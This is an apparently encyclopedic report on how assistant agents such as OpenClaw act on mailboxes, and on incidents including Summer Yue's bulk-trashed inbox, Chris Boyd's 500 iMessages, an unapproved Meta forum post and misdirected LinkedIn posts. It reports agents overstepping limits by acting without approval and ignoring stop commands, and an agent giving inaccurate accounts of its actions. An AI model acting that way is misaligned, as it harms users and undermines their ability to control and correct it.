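# Wrong deletions, emails and messages by personal assistant agents with access to an inbox

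## How an assistant agent reads and acts on a mailbox

A personal assistant agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks in a user's accounts by calling tools, often without a person approving each step. An agent with access to an email account can search, summarise, file and delete messages, draft replies and send new mail. If it also has access to a calendar, it can move meetings. The model itself only takes in and produces text, and ordinary software around it turns that text into a search, a deletion or a sent invitation.

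### OpenClaw

The best documented accident of this kind, an inbox deletion in February 2026, involved OpenClaw, a free and open-source agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started the project in November 2025. Users run OpenClaw on their own machines and give it orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Many have it organise their inbox and manage their calendar, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026).

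OpenClaw began as a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) used a script to list every first line that the project's README, the file that introduces the software, has had. The earliest, from 24 November 2025, is "Warelay — WhatsApp Relay CLI (Twilio)". The name became CLAWDIS on 3 December, and by 19 December the description was "Personal AI Assistant". The name changed to Clawdbot on 4 January 2026. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenClaw three days later. Articles from that winter about Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw all concern the same program.

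In February Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced that the project would go to an independent foundation. OpenClaw is now a non-profit with a full-time team, and it claims 4.5 million new "claws" (agents, not people) a week. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026 with simpler installation, a rebuilt browser app and sessions that several people can share. By the project's account, the release contained over 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), roughly half of all those OpenClaw had ever merged. A further release, *v2026.10.1*, added full backups. Dozens of smaller releases had also come out between February and July, so well over half of OpenClaw's code changes came after the February deletion. Documentation from late 2026 is therefore a good guide to how OpenClaw works now, but it is less certain to describe the versions people were running that winter.

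Even when an agent "runs on your own machine", the mail it reads usually travels to a model company's servers. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish journalist's look back after a year of use, recalls that even an old Android phone could run the software, though the Mac mini was the favourite. A company usually hosted the model, and the user paid for a subscription or for access to its programming interface. A user can run a model at home, but the hardware is expensive.

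### One request, from the chat app to the mailbox and back

Suppose a user on a train types into Telegram: what needs an answer today?

The message travels through Telegram's servers to the gateway, the OpenClaw process on the user's machine that links chat apps to the model and its tools. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a documentation page from May 2026, each machine has one gateway, which runs continuously and holds the connections to all the chat services. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the gateway connects to WhatsApp through the "linked devices" feature, much as a desktop copy of WhatsApp links to a phone. The same guide calls for a machine that stays on. A user who has only the chat app on a phone therefore has no direct control over the gateway running at home, and can instruct the agent only by sending a chat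 message, which the gateway has to receive and act on.

The gateway then starts a run, which is the chain of model outputs and tool calls that begins with a request and ends when the agent stops acting on it. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* divides a run into receiving the request, assembling the context, querying the model, executing tools, streaming the output and saving the record. Each conversation has a session with a stored transcript, and runs in the same session execute one at a time. If a run is already under way when the Telegram message arrives, a setting called the queue mode determines what happens to the message.

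The software assembles the model's context from OpenClaw's standing instructions, descriptions of the available "skills" (folders of written directions for particular jobs), some files from the user's workspace and the conversation so far. All of this must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. The model has no other access to the conversation, so a rule the user gave last Tuesday affects today's output only if the software has put it, or some version of it, into the window again. When a long session no longer fits, the software replaces the older part with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. At this point the window contains the user's question but no emails from the mailbox.

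So the model's first output is a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to do something. A screenshot from the February deletion, which Willison describes, shows the agent searching the Gmail inbox with a limit of 20 results. It did this through a tool labelled "Exec", which runs a command as if someone had typed it into a terminal. A call like that is the right start for the question from the train. But in the same chat, the agent also used "Exec" to put mail in the trash, so the software received both the search and the deletions as requests to run a command.

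Before a tool runs, OpenClaw checks the arguments against a schema, a description of the form they must take. A plugin can also block the call at this point. The schema check catches errors such as a word where a number should be, but it doesn't test whether an email was worth keeping. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, call the tool layer a "major risk-amplification point" because a reasoning error that would be harmless in a chatbot's answer becomes an action on a real system. Their analysis of security risks starts from an attacker, but this observation also applies when there is none.

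The command now contacts the mail provider and presents an access token, a string of characters that the provider issued when the user connected the account and that programs use in place of the password. The provider checks that the token is valid and that its scopes, or named permissions, cover the action, then carries it out. The provider doesn't receive what the user typed into Telegram, so a command to trash forty messages looks the same to it whether the user requested or forbade the deletion.

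For the harmless request, the provider returns a list of twenty messages. The software adds the list to the transcript and queries the model again. The model might then make three more tool calls to open the messages whose subject lines look urgent. The software adds their texts to the transcript, and the model writes an answer, for example that the landlord wants a date confirmed and a colleague needs a yes or no by five. The gateway passes the answer to Telegram and the run ends. Every call only read messages, so the worst possible outcome was a bad summary. A request to clear out the inbox repeats the same loop, perhaps hundreds of times, but with calls that change the mailbox, and the loop does not by itself require any human input between rounds.

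At the end of a run, the user reads the model's account of what the tools returned, not a log. If a search fails, OpenClaw shows its own warning only when the user would otherwise get no reply at all. In some cases the software instructs the model to report the failure, which helps, but the model may not follow the instruction.

The program has more safeguards against mechanical faults. If the model hits its output limit while writing a tool call, the unfinished call never executes, and the retry continues from the recorded results without repeating completed work. The program also skips certain automatic retries if an earlier failure may have had side effects. These are sensible protections against carrying out one instruction twice, but they don't prevent the program from carrying out a wrong instruction the first time.

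### Archiving, trash and permanent deletion

People say "get rid of" or "clear out" and rely on common sense to fill in the details. A mail provider offers several operations that could fit those words, and the agent has to pick one.

Archiving a message removes it from the inbox view but keeps it in the mailbox, where the user can still find it by searching. For someone who uses the inbox as a to-do list, though, archiving an electricity bill can have the same effect as deleting it, because the bill is no longer where they would notice it.

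Trashing a message moves it to a folder from which the user can restore it for a limited time, so the damage depends on how soon the user notices. They can restore everything that same evening, but may find the folder already empty if they only notice when looking for a receipt months later.

The user cannot restore a permanently deleted message. An agent can delete messages permanently with a command that skips the trash, or by moving them to the trash and then emptying it as part of the same tidying. The second route may be easy to overlook, since neither step sounds especially drastic.

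This also means that reports of agents "deleting" mail need careful reading. The word can mean that the user could restore the message in a minute or that it is permanently gone, and someone writing about it in a panic may not yet know which.

### The commercial assistants

OpenClaw was one of several such agents by late 2026. Xataka lists agents from Perplexity, Nvidia and Google among those that followed it, and says Xiaomi and LG built theirs on OpenClaw. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. At about the same time, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run around the clock on the company's servers.

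Claude Duet, which Anthropic aims at professionals and small business owners, is the clearest case of a commercial assistant that works on mail. According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, from October 2026, Duet sends its user a morning briefing drawn from the inbox, calendar and other apps, and can check those accounts again every few hours. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* reports that it can also prepare replies and find missed Gmail messages. At the time, Duet was a research preview with a waiting list, for paying subscribers in the United States. A request to Duet follows much the same path as one to OpenClaw, except that a virtual machine in Anthropic's cloud replaces the Mac mini.

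Duet differs more in what it may do without asking. According to Business Today, it needs the user's approval before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes files. A program that The Indian Express calls an "auto mode classifier" approves other actions in the user's place. Neither outlet lists archiving an email among the actions that need a person's approval. Before connecting the account, a careful user would want to find out whether moving an email to the trash counts as deleting a file.

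How much the rivals do with mail is less clear. The Indian Express names OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini Spark and Apple's redesigned Siri AI as competitors, all of them general assistants. The examples in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) come from other kinds of work. Muse books event tickets, tracks expenses and audits subscriptions, and a dot builds and tests apps on whichever of their computers the user picks.

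### Four kinds of mishap

This report covers mishaps in which an agent goes beyond what its user wanted without an attacker steering it. It excludes malicious skills and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Jin and colleagues describe many of these attacks, but the remedies are partly different, because a filter for hostile text doesn't help when none of the text in the context window is hostile. One often can't tell an attack from an accident by looking only at the state of the mailbox. The stored transcript is better evidence because it contains both what the user asked and what the agent read.

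The first condition depends on what the user wanted, which may differ from what they typed. A user who writes "delete the old newsletters" has little reason to complain if the agent deletes a newsletter they were fond of, but good reason to complain if it deletes ten years of tax receipts. In cases between these, reasonable people would disagree about whether the agent went too far.

Wrong deletion or archiving, the kind of error that made the news in February, happens when the agent removes messages that the user wanted to keep or removes them before the user has agreed.

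Wrong sending covers an email or chat message that goes to the wrong person, has the wrong content, or should not have been sent at all. In one use that OpenClaw advertises, your brother asks by iMessage which iPad you bought for your dad, you tell the agent to find the answer in your email and send it to him, and "The Claw just does it." If there are two receipts and the agent picks the older one, it sends your brother the wrong answer before you have seen it. A more serious case of the same error would be sending a client the wrong quotation.

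An agent makes a wrong calendar change when it moves, cancels, creates or accepts an event and the user did not want it to. The change may well send messages too, since calendar services can notify all the other guests.

Unlike the other failures, not surfacing an important message is a case of the agent doing too little. It belongs with them because a user who relies on an agent to watch the inbox stops watching it, so a missed message does as much harm as a deleted one. OpenClaw suggests having the agent look out for emails from the children's school and pass on anything important, such as homework that is due. A parent who sets this up has, in effect, stopped reading the school's emails.

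Such a failure can happen in several ways. A search limited to 20 results leaves out the twenty-first message, and the summary may still read as complete. The model can also misjudge what is urgent. Business Today reports that Duet has this weakness and also misses updates that arrive between checks. The check itself can also fail. OpenClaw posts a short notice to the chat when a run that a user started ends without an answer, but for a background run it records the failure without posting that notice. Some failures raise an alert another way. Otherwise the parent sees an empty chat, just as they would if the school had not written.

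## The OpenClaw inbox deletion of February 2026

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent trashed and archived many messages in Summer Yue's mailbox, although she had told it only to suggest which ones to remove. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems act as people intend. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, she researched alignment at Google Brain and DeepMind, then led machine-learning research at Scale AI before joining Meta.

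Nearly everything known about the accident comes from Yue, who described it on X, posted screenshots of the chat and answered questions in the replies. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not verify what happened to the mailbox and that Yue did not respond to its request for comment. PC Gamer wondered whether any of it was real. A hoax seems unlikely, because Yue had little to gain from inventing a story that embarrassed her professionally, and the commands in her screenshots are the kind that OpenClaw sends. Still, no outlet reports having seen the mailbox or the stored transcript.

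### From the toy inbox to the real one

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and gave it orders from her phone. Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that she sent them over WhatsApp. For some weeks she had used it on what she called a toy inbox, which held mail she cared less about. It worked well there and, she said, "gained" her trust.

OpenClaw reads standing instructions from text files whose names end in ".md", and some of these told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduces a reply in which Yue said that before the accident she had also taken the precaution of deleting every such instruction she could find.

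Then she had the agent work on her real inbox. She asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to". In the much-shared post, she shortened this to "confirm before acting". The full wording is a better guide to how clear the order was, because she asked for suggestions and separately forbade action.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old mail from some of Yue's other accounts when she added this one, which held her personal email. The article gives no source for this, but it fits her use of the word "too". If the report is right, the agent had permission to archive messages in some accounts but only to make suggestions in this one, within the same conversation.

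### Three minutes in the chat

The messages in the main screenshot are timestamped 6:00 to 6:03 PM, but none of the accounts gives the day. Landymore dates Yue's post to Sunday, 22 February, while the copies embedded in news articles are dated 23 February, probably because of time zones. One of the agent's commands used 15 February as a cut-off, so the run most likely took place in the week before she posted.

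Willison quoted the post on his blog and added a written description of the screenshot for readers who cannot see images. According to that description, grey blocks partly cover the email addresses, which the agent stored in variables named ACCT. Such variables let later commands refer to an account without spelling out its address.

Some of the lines are comments, which start with a hash sign and are skipped by the computer when it runs the command. One comment reads "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages "already in my keep list". Another reads "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it", and a third is a reminder to repeat the process until no old mail is left.

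These lines were comments inside commands the agent was sending to the terminal, and they might have been the same if Yue had typed nothing. Landymore, however, presents them as the agent's answers to her, as though it had understood her objections and dismissed them. The comments give only the purpose of each command, and Willison doesn't describe the results, so a reader can tell that the agent set out to trash old mail in bulk and kept going, but not how many messages each command moved.

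The mention of a keep list suggests that the agent had already done some sorting, roughly as Yue had asked. It then carried out its own proposal. The other two comments don't mention the list, so it is unclear whether the list still protected anything by the time of the later commands.

Yue's first message, at 6:00 PM, was "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing". At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. She never sent the word "stop" by itself. According to a reply on X that PC Gamer quotes, that would have aborted the run.

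Yue then ran to the Mac mini and, as she later told the agent, "killed all the processes on the host", meaning that she shut down the programs running on the machine. She didn't say in her published posts how long after the 6:03 message she did this, or how much more mail the agent removed in the meantime.

At least one news report gives a different ending. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, writes that the agent eventually recognised its error, made itself a new rule and "then proceeded to stop its destructive activity". This contradicts Yue's statement that she could not stop it until she killed the processes, and it is hard to reconcile with Çıtak's own earlier sentence about her having to reach the computer. Yue's version is more reliable, since she was there and the screenshots show her message to the agent.

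### The agent's admission and its new rule

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act until she approved. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the reply, which began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without first showing her a plan or getting her approval.

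In its reply, the agent also said it had written a "hard rule" into MEMORY.md, its long-term memory file: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". The rule prohibited autonomous bulk operations on email, messages, calendars or anything else external. The agent ended the reply with an apology and the sentence "It won't happen again."

Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* read too much into the agent's reply by taking it as an acknowledgement that the agent remembered the order and broke it anyway. Yue's question had just restated the order, so the model could have answered "Yes, I remember" whether or not the original sentence was in its context window while it was trashing mail. Its description of the trashing and archiving is somewhat better evidence, because the results of the commands may still have been in the transcript, though "hundreds" could still have been a guess.

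The new rule that the bot promised to follow is more text for the model to read. Tom's Hardware says that the contents of MEMORY.md in effect survive compaction, which would make the rule harder to lose than a line in a chat. But a model can still misread or ignore a written instruction, as several people pointed out to Yue on X. Landymore worried that Yue, or another enthusiast in her position, might trust the bot's promise.

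### Yue's explanation

Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that her real inbox was "too huge" and triggered it, and that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Neither she nor the outlets that quote her say how she reached this conclusion. She may have seen a notice of the compaction or inferred it from what the agent did.

The TechCrunch article presents the explanation as Yue's belief and says only that the agent "may have skipped" her last prompt, while TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) states it as fact. TechBriefly also reports that users have filed complaints about losing days of context to compaction, which gives the mechanism some support. So the explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence would be the summary that OpenClaw wrote during Yue's session, which she does not appear to have published.

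The explanation is also incomplete, as Yue herself noticed. Losing "don't action until I tell you to" would remove a prohibition, but it would not by itself give the agent a reason to start trashing mail, since she had asked for suggestions in the rest of the sentence. Someone on X suggested that leftover instructions to be proactive had given it one. Yue replied that she had deleted the ones she could find and might have missed something: "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

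TechCrunch suggests that the agent may instead have fallen back on its instructions from the toy inbox. The report in Tom's Hardware is consistent with a similar explanation. If the agent was already archiving old mail elsewhere, a summary such as "cleaning up old mail, now including this inbox" would have been enough for it to treat a request for advice as a continuation of that job. This is conjecture, but it doesn't depend on a leftover "be proactive" line, and it would explain why the comments keep mentioning "old" mail.

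Compaction also can't fully explain what happened in those three minutes. Yue sent her orders to stop after the trouble had begun, so the loss of her original instruction doesn't explain why they had no effect. The Indian Express conflates the two failures when it writes that she told the agent to stop and "the bot lost the command during compaction". Yue said this only about her original instruction.

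When a software developer asked whether she had been testing the guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake, Yue answered "Rookie mistake tbh". She said she had grown overconfident because the workflow had gone well on the toy inbox for weeks. Her answer is a little hard on herself, because she had tried the agent on unimportant mail first, forbidden it to act and edited its standing instructions, which is more than many users would have done. But each of these measures depended on how the model behaved, and in the published account nothing outside the model required her approval before commands ran.

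### From "hundreds" to "her entire inbox"

The figure of "hundreds" comes from the agent's own admission and covers both trashed and archived messages. The admission doesn't include separate counts, so the number of trashed messages is unknown.

A more exact number, "more than 200" or "over 200", appeared on 24 February in both TechBriefly and Çıtak's article. Both attribute it to Yue, but none of the posts they quote contains it, and neither article gives another source. The two articles also share much of their background material, in nearly the same order, including a claim about 1.5 million OpenClaw agents of which roughly 18 percent misbehaved. They probably drew on a common source, or one drew on the other, so they should not count as two independent confirmations. The number is compatible with "hundreds" and may be right, but it has no traceable source.

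IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says that Yue watched as "thousands of messages vanished" and sprinted across her home. Neither detail is in her quoted posts or in the published descriptions of the screenshots. An Indian Express article says first that the bot "deleted all her emails", but later that it bulk-trashed and archived hundreds "across accounts". "Across accounts" could come from the several addresses in the screenshot, but the agent's admission refers to a single inbox, whose name is redacted.

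Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that OpenClaw "wipes the inbox", and 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* makes much the same claim in its title. Gizmodo reported that Yue said the agent had deleted her entire inbox. She actually wrote that she watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox", which describes something in progress, and her next sentences are about stopping it. The commands don't support "entire" either, because all three comments concern old mail, and the one with a date would have left everything from the most recent days alone.

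By March the stronger version of the story had reached a conference. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post had close to 10 million views and that speakers discussed it at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, described Yue as Meta's head of AI safety and told the audience that OpenClaw had "deleted her entire inbox". Crawford's questions about how to test such agents don't depend on the exaggeration. Later in the article, Ahmed refers to "a few lost emails".

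### What Yue has not said

As far as is known, Yue has not said publicly whether she got the mail back. She may have been able to restore all of it, since the agent's admission mentions only trashing and archiving, both of which a user can normally reverse if they act in time. But "nuke" could mean several things, and Willison's description doesn't include the full command behind that comment, so some of the mail may be permanently lost.

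The published accounts also don't give the version of OpenClaw she was running, the model it used or the size of the inbox. The only settings they mention are her edits to the ".md" files. Without the version and settings, nobody can rerun the case under the same conditions or say with confidence that a later release would have prevented the deletion.

### How the incident databases classified it

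The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, lists the case as *Incident 1542* (2026). According to the entry, an agent "reportedly tried to delete" Yue's emails despite her commands to stop, which leaves unclear whether any were deleted. The entry, which the editors created on 18 June, dates the incident to 23 February, the date on embedded copies of her post. It is based on one report, from Business Insider.

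The entry lists Peter Steinberger among the alleged developers and Yue among both the alleged deployers and the harmed parties. It does not list Meta as a developer or deployer, which makes sense because the mailbox was personal and Yue described the machine as her own. The entry also lists "OpenClaw users" and "Email account holders" as harmed parties, but it describes harm only to Yue.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects and automatically sorts news reports about AI. Its entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, classifies the case as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, rather than a hazard. It lists the harm as economic or property damage and puts the number of emails in the hundreds. The monitor labels the entry's summary and reasoning as AI-generated and not representative of the OECD's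 official views. The reasoning counts the deletion as harm to property but does not address whether Yue could have recovered the emails from the trash.

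## Messages and calendar changes that agents made in error

Less than three weeks before Yue posted about her inbox, another OpenClaw user made the news because his agent had flooded people with messages. His case and most of the others below each rest on one person's account. The exception is an accident inside Meta, which the company confirmed.

### Chris Boyd's 500 iMessages

An OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 messages to Chris Boyd, a software engineer, and his wife, and also wrote to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (4 February 2026). Boyd had started using OpenClaw at the end of January. At first he had it send a daily news digest to his inbox, and then he gave it access to Apple's iMessage.

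"I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous," Boyd told Bloomberg. The Star carries the full Bloomberg article under the title *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*. Boyd has since added his own security patches to OpenClaw's code. The article omits the text of the messages, what Boyd had asked the agent to do with iMessage, how long the flood lasted and how he ended it.

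In the emailed remarks that Bloomberg printed, Steinberger didn't deny that the messages went out. "It's simply not done yet – but we're getting there," he wrote, adding that the project was for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". He rejected Boyd's complaint that he had released it too early, saying he had built it in the open from the start. He also said the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines, though he accepted that no setup was "perfectly secure".

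This defence is only partly convincing. Boyd is a professional software developer and could patch the program himself, so he was close to the kind of user Steinberger described. The guidelines also gave little warning. OpenClaw's *iMessage*, a documentation page from about that time, opens with a beginner's setup that uses whichever Messages account is already signed in on the Mac. Further down, it offers a separate Apple ID for the bot as an option for people who want to keep their personal Messages "clean". By September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security and access control* gave firmer advice. It recommends against full autonomy over personal messages and suggests a separate number or account, with the agent drafting messages and the user approving them.

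Bloomberg does not give a technical cause. Much of its article is about prompt injection, but it does not suggest that an attacker had written to Boyd. At least two things in OpenClaw could produce unwanted iMessages, although no source connects either to his case.

One possible explanation is pairing, which OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes as the owner's explicit approval step. When someone the owner hasn't approved writes to the linked account, the software replies with a short code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. This keeps strangers out of an account that belongs only to the bot, but on the owner's personal account, the unapproved senders may include people the owner knows, such as a dentist or neighbours. Pairing could therefore explain the messages to random contacts. It is a poor explanation for 500 messages to two people, because a code stays valid for an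 hour and current versions allow only three pending requests per channel.

The other possibility is an echo. When an agent writes to its owner from the owner's own account, the software may treat that message as a new one and have the agent answer it, which produces another message. OpenClaw's developers evidently ran into something similar, since a change to the iMessage code, *fix(imessage): dedupe reflected self-chat duplicates*, makes the software drop messages it labels "self-chat echo". An echo fits the volume much better, at least for the messages to Boyd himself, but it is still a guess.

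Boyd's story has also changed slightly in retelling. *Is OpenClaw Safe?*, a post on the Privacy.com blog, says an agent sent over 500 unsolicited messages "to contacts". Bloomberg reported that those messages went to Boyd and his wife, and gave no number for anyone else.

### Pairing codes for a girlfriend and a mother-in-law

In *My OpenClaw Randomly Messaged My Girlfriend*, Gu (2026) describes moving his agent from WhatsApp to the chat service Discord and believing that he had disconnected WhatsApp. That night, every WhatsApp message from his girlfriend triggered a pairing request in reply. She woke up to "a bunch of weird automated messages". When Gu woke up, he had a notice on Discord that WhatsApp required pairing.

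Gu found that OpenClaw's configuration file still contained his WhatsApp credentials and phone number, and that WhatsApp still listed OpenClaw as a linked device. When the gateway starts, it tries to connect to every chat service in the configuration file. He deleted the entry, unlinked the device and reassured his girlfriend.

Gu's account is the only one, but it agrees with OpenClaw's documentation. The word "randomly" in his title is misleading, because each message was a reply to one from his girlfriend. The agent probably didn't decide to send them. According to the documentation, a message from an unapproved sender never reaches the model, so a fixed rule in the gateway would have sent the replies. The documentation's answer to whether OpenClaw will message a user's WhatsApp contacts is "No", with the explanation that it only replies to chats it receives or sends what the user tells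 it to. Gu's girlfriend was writing to Gu, but OpenClaw treated her messages as chats it had received.

*The WhatsApp Security Nightmare* (2026) describes a second, less clear case. A blogger reports that messages containing a WhatsApp pairing code went from his account to several contacts, including his mother-in-law. He believed this was the code that links a new device to a WhatsApp account. If he was right, a recipient could have used it to take over his account.

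But the description fits OpenClaw's own pairing code equally well, and that code is far less dangerous. It only lets the recipient ask to talk to the bot, and the owner can refuse. The blogger doesn't reproduce the message, so it's unclear which code it contained. He searched for a trigger and never found one, although he noted that the gateway had WhatsApp switched on and could reply automatically. If the code was OpenClaw's, the trigger may have been a message from his mother-in-law. He disabled the gateway, unlinked WhatsApp and removed a separate tool that could also send messages. Nobody else has confirmed the story.

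### The answer on Meta's internal forum

A Meta engineer had an in-house agent analyse a technical question that an employee had asked on an internal forum. The agent did the analysis and then, in March 2026, posted a reply on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information broke the story, citing internal communications and an incident report.

The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. Staff had access for almost two hours to company and user data that they weren't authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, confirmed the incident to The Verge but said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

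In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Clayton describes the agent as "similar in nature to OpenClaw within a secure development environment". Clayton also plays down its part, saying that it only answered a question, that a footer identified it as a bot, and that the person who acted on the answer could have made other checks. This may all be true, and people post bad technical advice too, but if the engineer had received the answer as a draft, someone would have had a chance to catch the mistake before a colleague relied on it.

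It's less certain that the answer went to the wrong audience. The Verge writes that it was meant only for the employee who requested it, but also that it isn't clear whether that employee planned to post it publicly. The reports agree that the agent posted without approval. This is the best documented case here, since the evidence includes internal documents and the company's confirmation. The agent was a workplace tool and the reports don't mention an inbox, but an assistant with permission to send email could make the same mistake.

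### Test posts on other people's LinkedIn profiles

The writer of a newsletter for company founders wanted to schedule a couple of posts on his own LinkedIn profile for 23 to 25 February. He gave his OpenClaw agent, Valet, an access key and a documentation link for a service that publishes to several social networks, according to Founders Pack Wolfcast's *I'm Still Recovering from Clawdbot's betrayal*. The key also gave access to the profiles of people who were testing one of his products.

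Posts then appeared on the profiles of eight to ten people. One read "Testing automated posting via API" and another promoted a company called FlashLabs. When he asked Valet whether it had posted to every account, it replied, "I only specified your account."

That was partly true. The agent later said it had included the right account number but put it in the wrong part of the request. The number belonged inside a list of platforms. The service seems to have ignored the misplaced number and published to all accounts because none was specified. This diagnosis comes from the agent, which had already been wrong once, but it is specific enough to check against the service's documentation.

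The timing is less clear because the writer first says in the newsletter that Valet published everything immediately, then says that one post went out early on 23 February and that he cancelled the rest. He urgently asked people by text, Slack and email to delete the posts, starting with clients and business partners. Most confirmed within 30 minutes that they had, and he reports no lasting damage. His account is the only one, though it contains more technical detail than most.

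### The letter to an insurer

In another story, an agent wrote to its user's insurance company. The insurer is Lemonade in some retellings, but both it and the user are unnamed in the three accounts discussed here, which differ slightly on what happened.

According to the Privacy.com post, the agent started a dispute by accident "because of a misinterpreted response". The post doesn't specify whose response, so the agent might have misread a letter from the insurer or taken something the user wrote as permission to object. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* says the agent drafted and sent a legal rebuttal without being asked, and that the result was in the user's favour. This account appears in a passage about OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals so that it can act without a new request. The heartbeat would be a different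 cause from a misread reply, although both could have played a part.

Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, writes that the agent escalated a dispute and that the insurer reopened its investigation. Li is an actuary but cites no source inside the insurance business, only the Privacy.com post. The article also calls the deletion of Yue's inbox "irreversible", which nobody has established. The insurer story may well be true, but it is the weakest evidence here because we have neither the letter nor the user's own account.

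The good outcome shouldn't count for much, because an unplanned legal letter could hurt a user who has decided to drop a claim or is talking to a lawyer. Li points out that the law treats AI agents as tools and attributes their actions to their owners. The user might therefore have trouble disowning the letter.

### A gym booking, but no cancelled meeting

In August 2026 an OpenClaw agent reportedly removed another person from a gym's waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). Judging by the title of TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, the user had asked for something like "move me to the top of the list". Moving one person up a waiting list moves someone else down, so the request was already a little unfair, but the user might reasonably have expected the agent to ask the gym.

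This case is the closest to a calendar error, but the agent changed a business's booking system, not the user's calendar. In none of these cases did an agent wrongly move or cancel a meeting, or wrongly send an invitation, so there is no calendar case as well attested as Boyd's messages or Yue's deleted mail. None of the cases involves a commercial assistant such as Claude Duet either.

That is weak evidence that such errors are rare. When an agent moves a meeting to the wrong afternoon, someone usually has to apologize, but few people would write a blog post about it. Duet was also barely available by October 2026. OpenClaw had many more users by then, and some of them, like Gu and the LinkedIn writer, already had a blog or newsletter where they could publish complaints.

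### Sorting the cases by cause

The LinkedIn posts are the clearest example of a wrong recipient, and they also show a limit of asking the user for approval. If Valet had asked "Post this to your LinkedIn profile?", the writer would presumably have said yes, and the service would still have published to everyone. A useful request would have had to show which accounts the service was about to use, but Valet was wrong about which accounts those were.

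The insurer dispute is the only example of an agent misreading a reply, and only in Privacy.com's version. In TechRadar's version, the agent sent a message it should have left as a draft, as in the Meta forum post. An approval gate, a software check that holds an action until a person allows it, would have helped most with this second kind of error. The engineer at Meta could at least have read the answer before it appeared.

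The main problem in Boyd's case was the several hundred messages that followed the first few, which alone would have been only a nuisance. Nobody has published the cause, but a cap on the number of messages would have reduced the harm regardless.

The gym booking and the pairing codes had other causes. The gym booking went wrong because of how the agent pursued its user's goal. The pairing codes sent to Gu's girlfriend, and perhaps those sent to the mother-in-law, came from OpenClaw's default handling of unapproved senders on a personal account. No instruction to the agent would have prevented them, because the incoming messages never reached the model, so Gu had to disconnect the account.

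## Choosing what access to grant

Yue's precautions all depended on the model following written instructions. A mail provider enforces access scopes even when the model ignores its instructions. If her agent had held a read-only token, Google would have refused every command to trash a message, regardless of how compaction had changed her original instruction. She has not published which credentials the agent used, but they must have allowed trashing.

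### Five ways into a mailbox

An assistant that a company hosts normally connects through OAuth, a standard that lets a program access an account without being given the password. The company's app sends the user to a consent screen at Google or Microsoft, which lists the scopes the app is requesting. If the user agrees, the provider issues an access token and usually a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens later, so the assistant can still have access months after the user has forgotten about it. The user can revoke the grant in the provider's account settings, and often in the assistant's own settings too. Using the provider's settings is safer because it doesn't rely on the assistant to give up its access.

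People who run their own agent can register their own OAuth client, which is the provider's record of a program that may ask for access. They create a project in the provider's developer console, download its credentials and then consent to their own program's access. *Wrangling my email with Claude Code*, by the developer jlongster, describes roughly this arrangement. He wanted Anthropic's coding agent to reach Gmail directly from his computer and considered writing a document that told it where his OAuth credentials were, then turned the idea into a skill. This arrangement lets the user pick the scopes, but the credentials are on the same machine as the agent. The user can end the access by revoking the grant or deleting the client.

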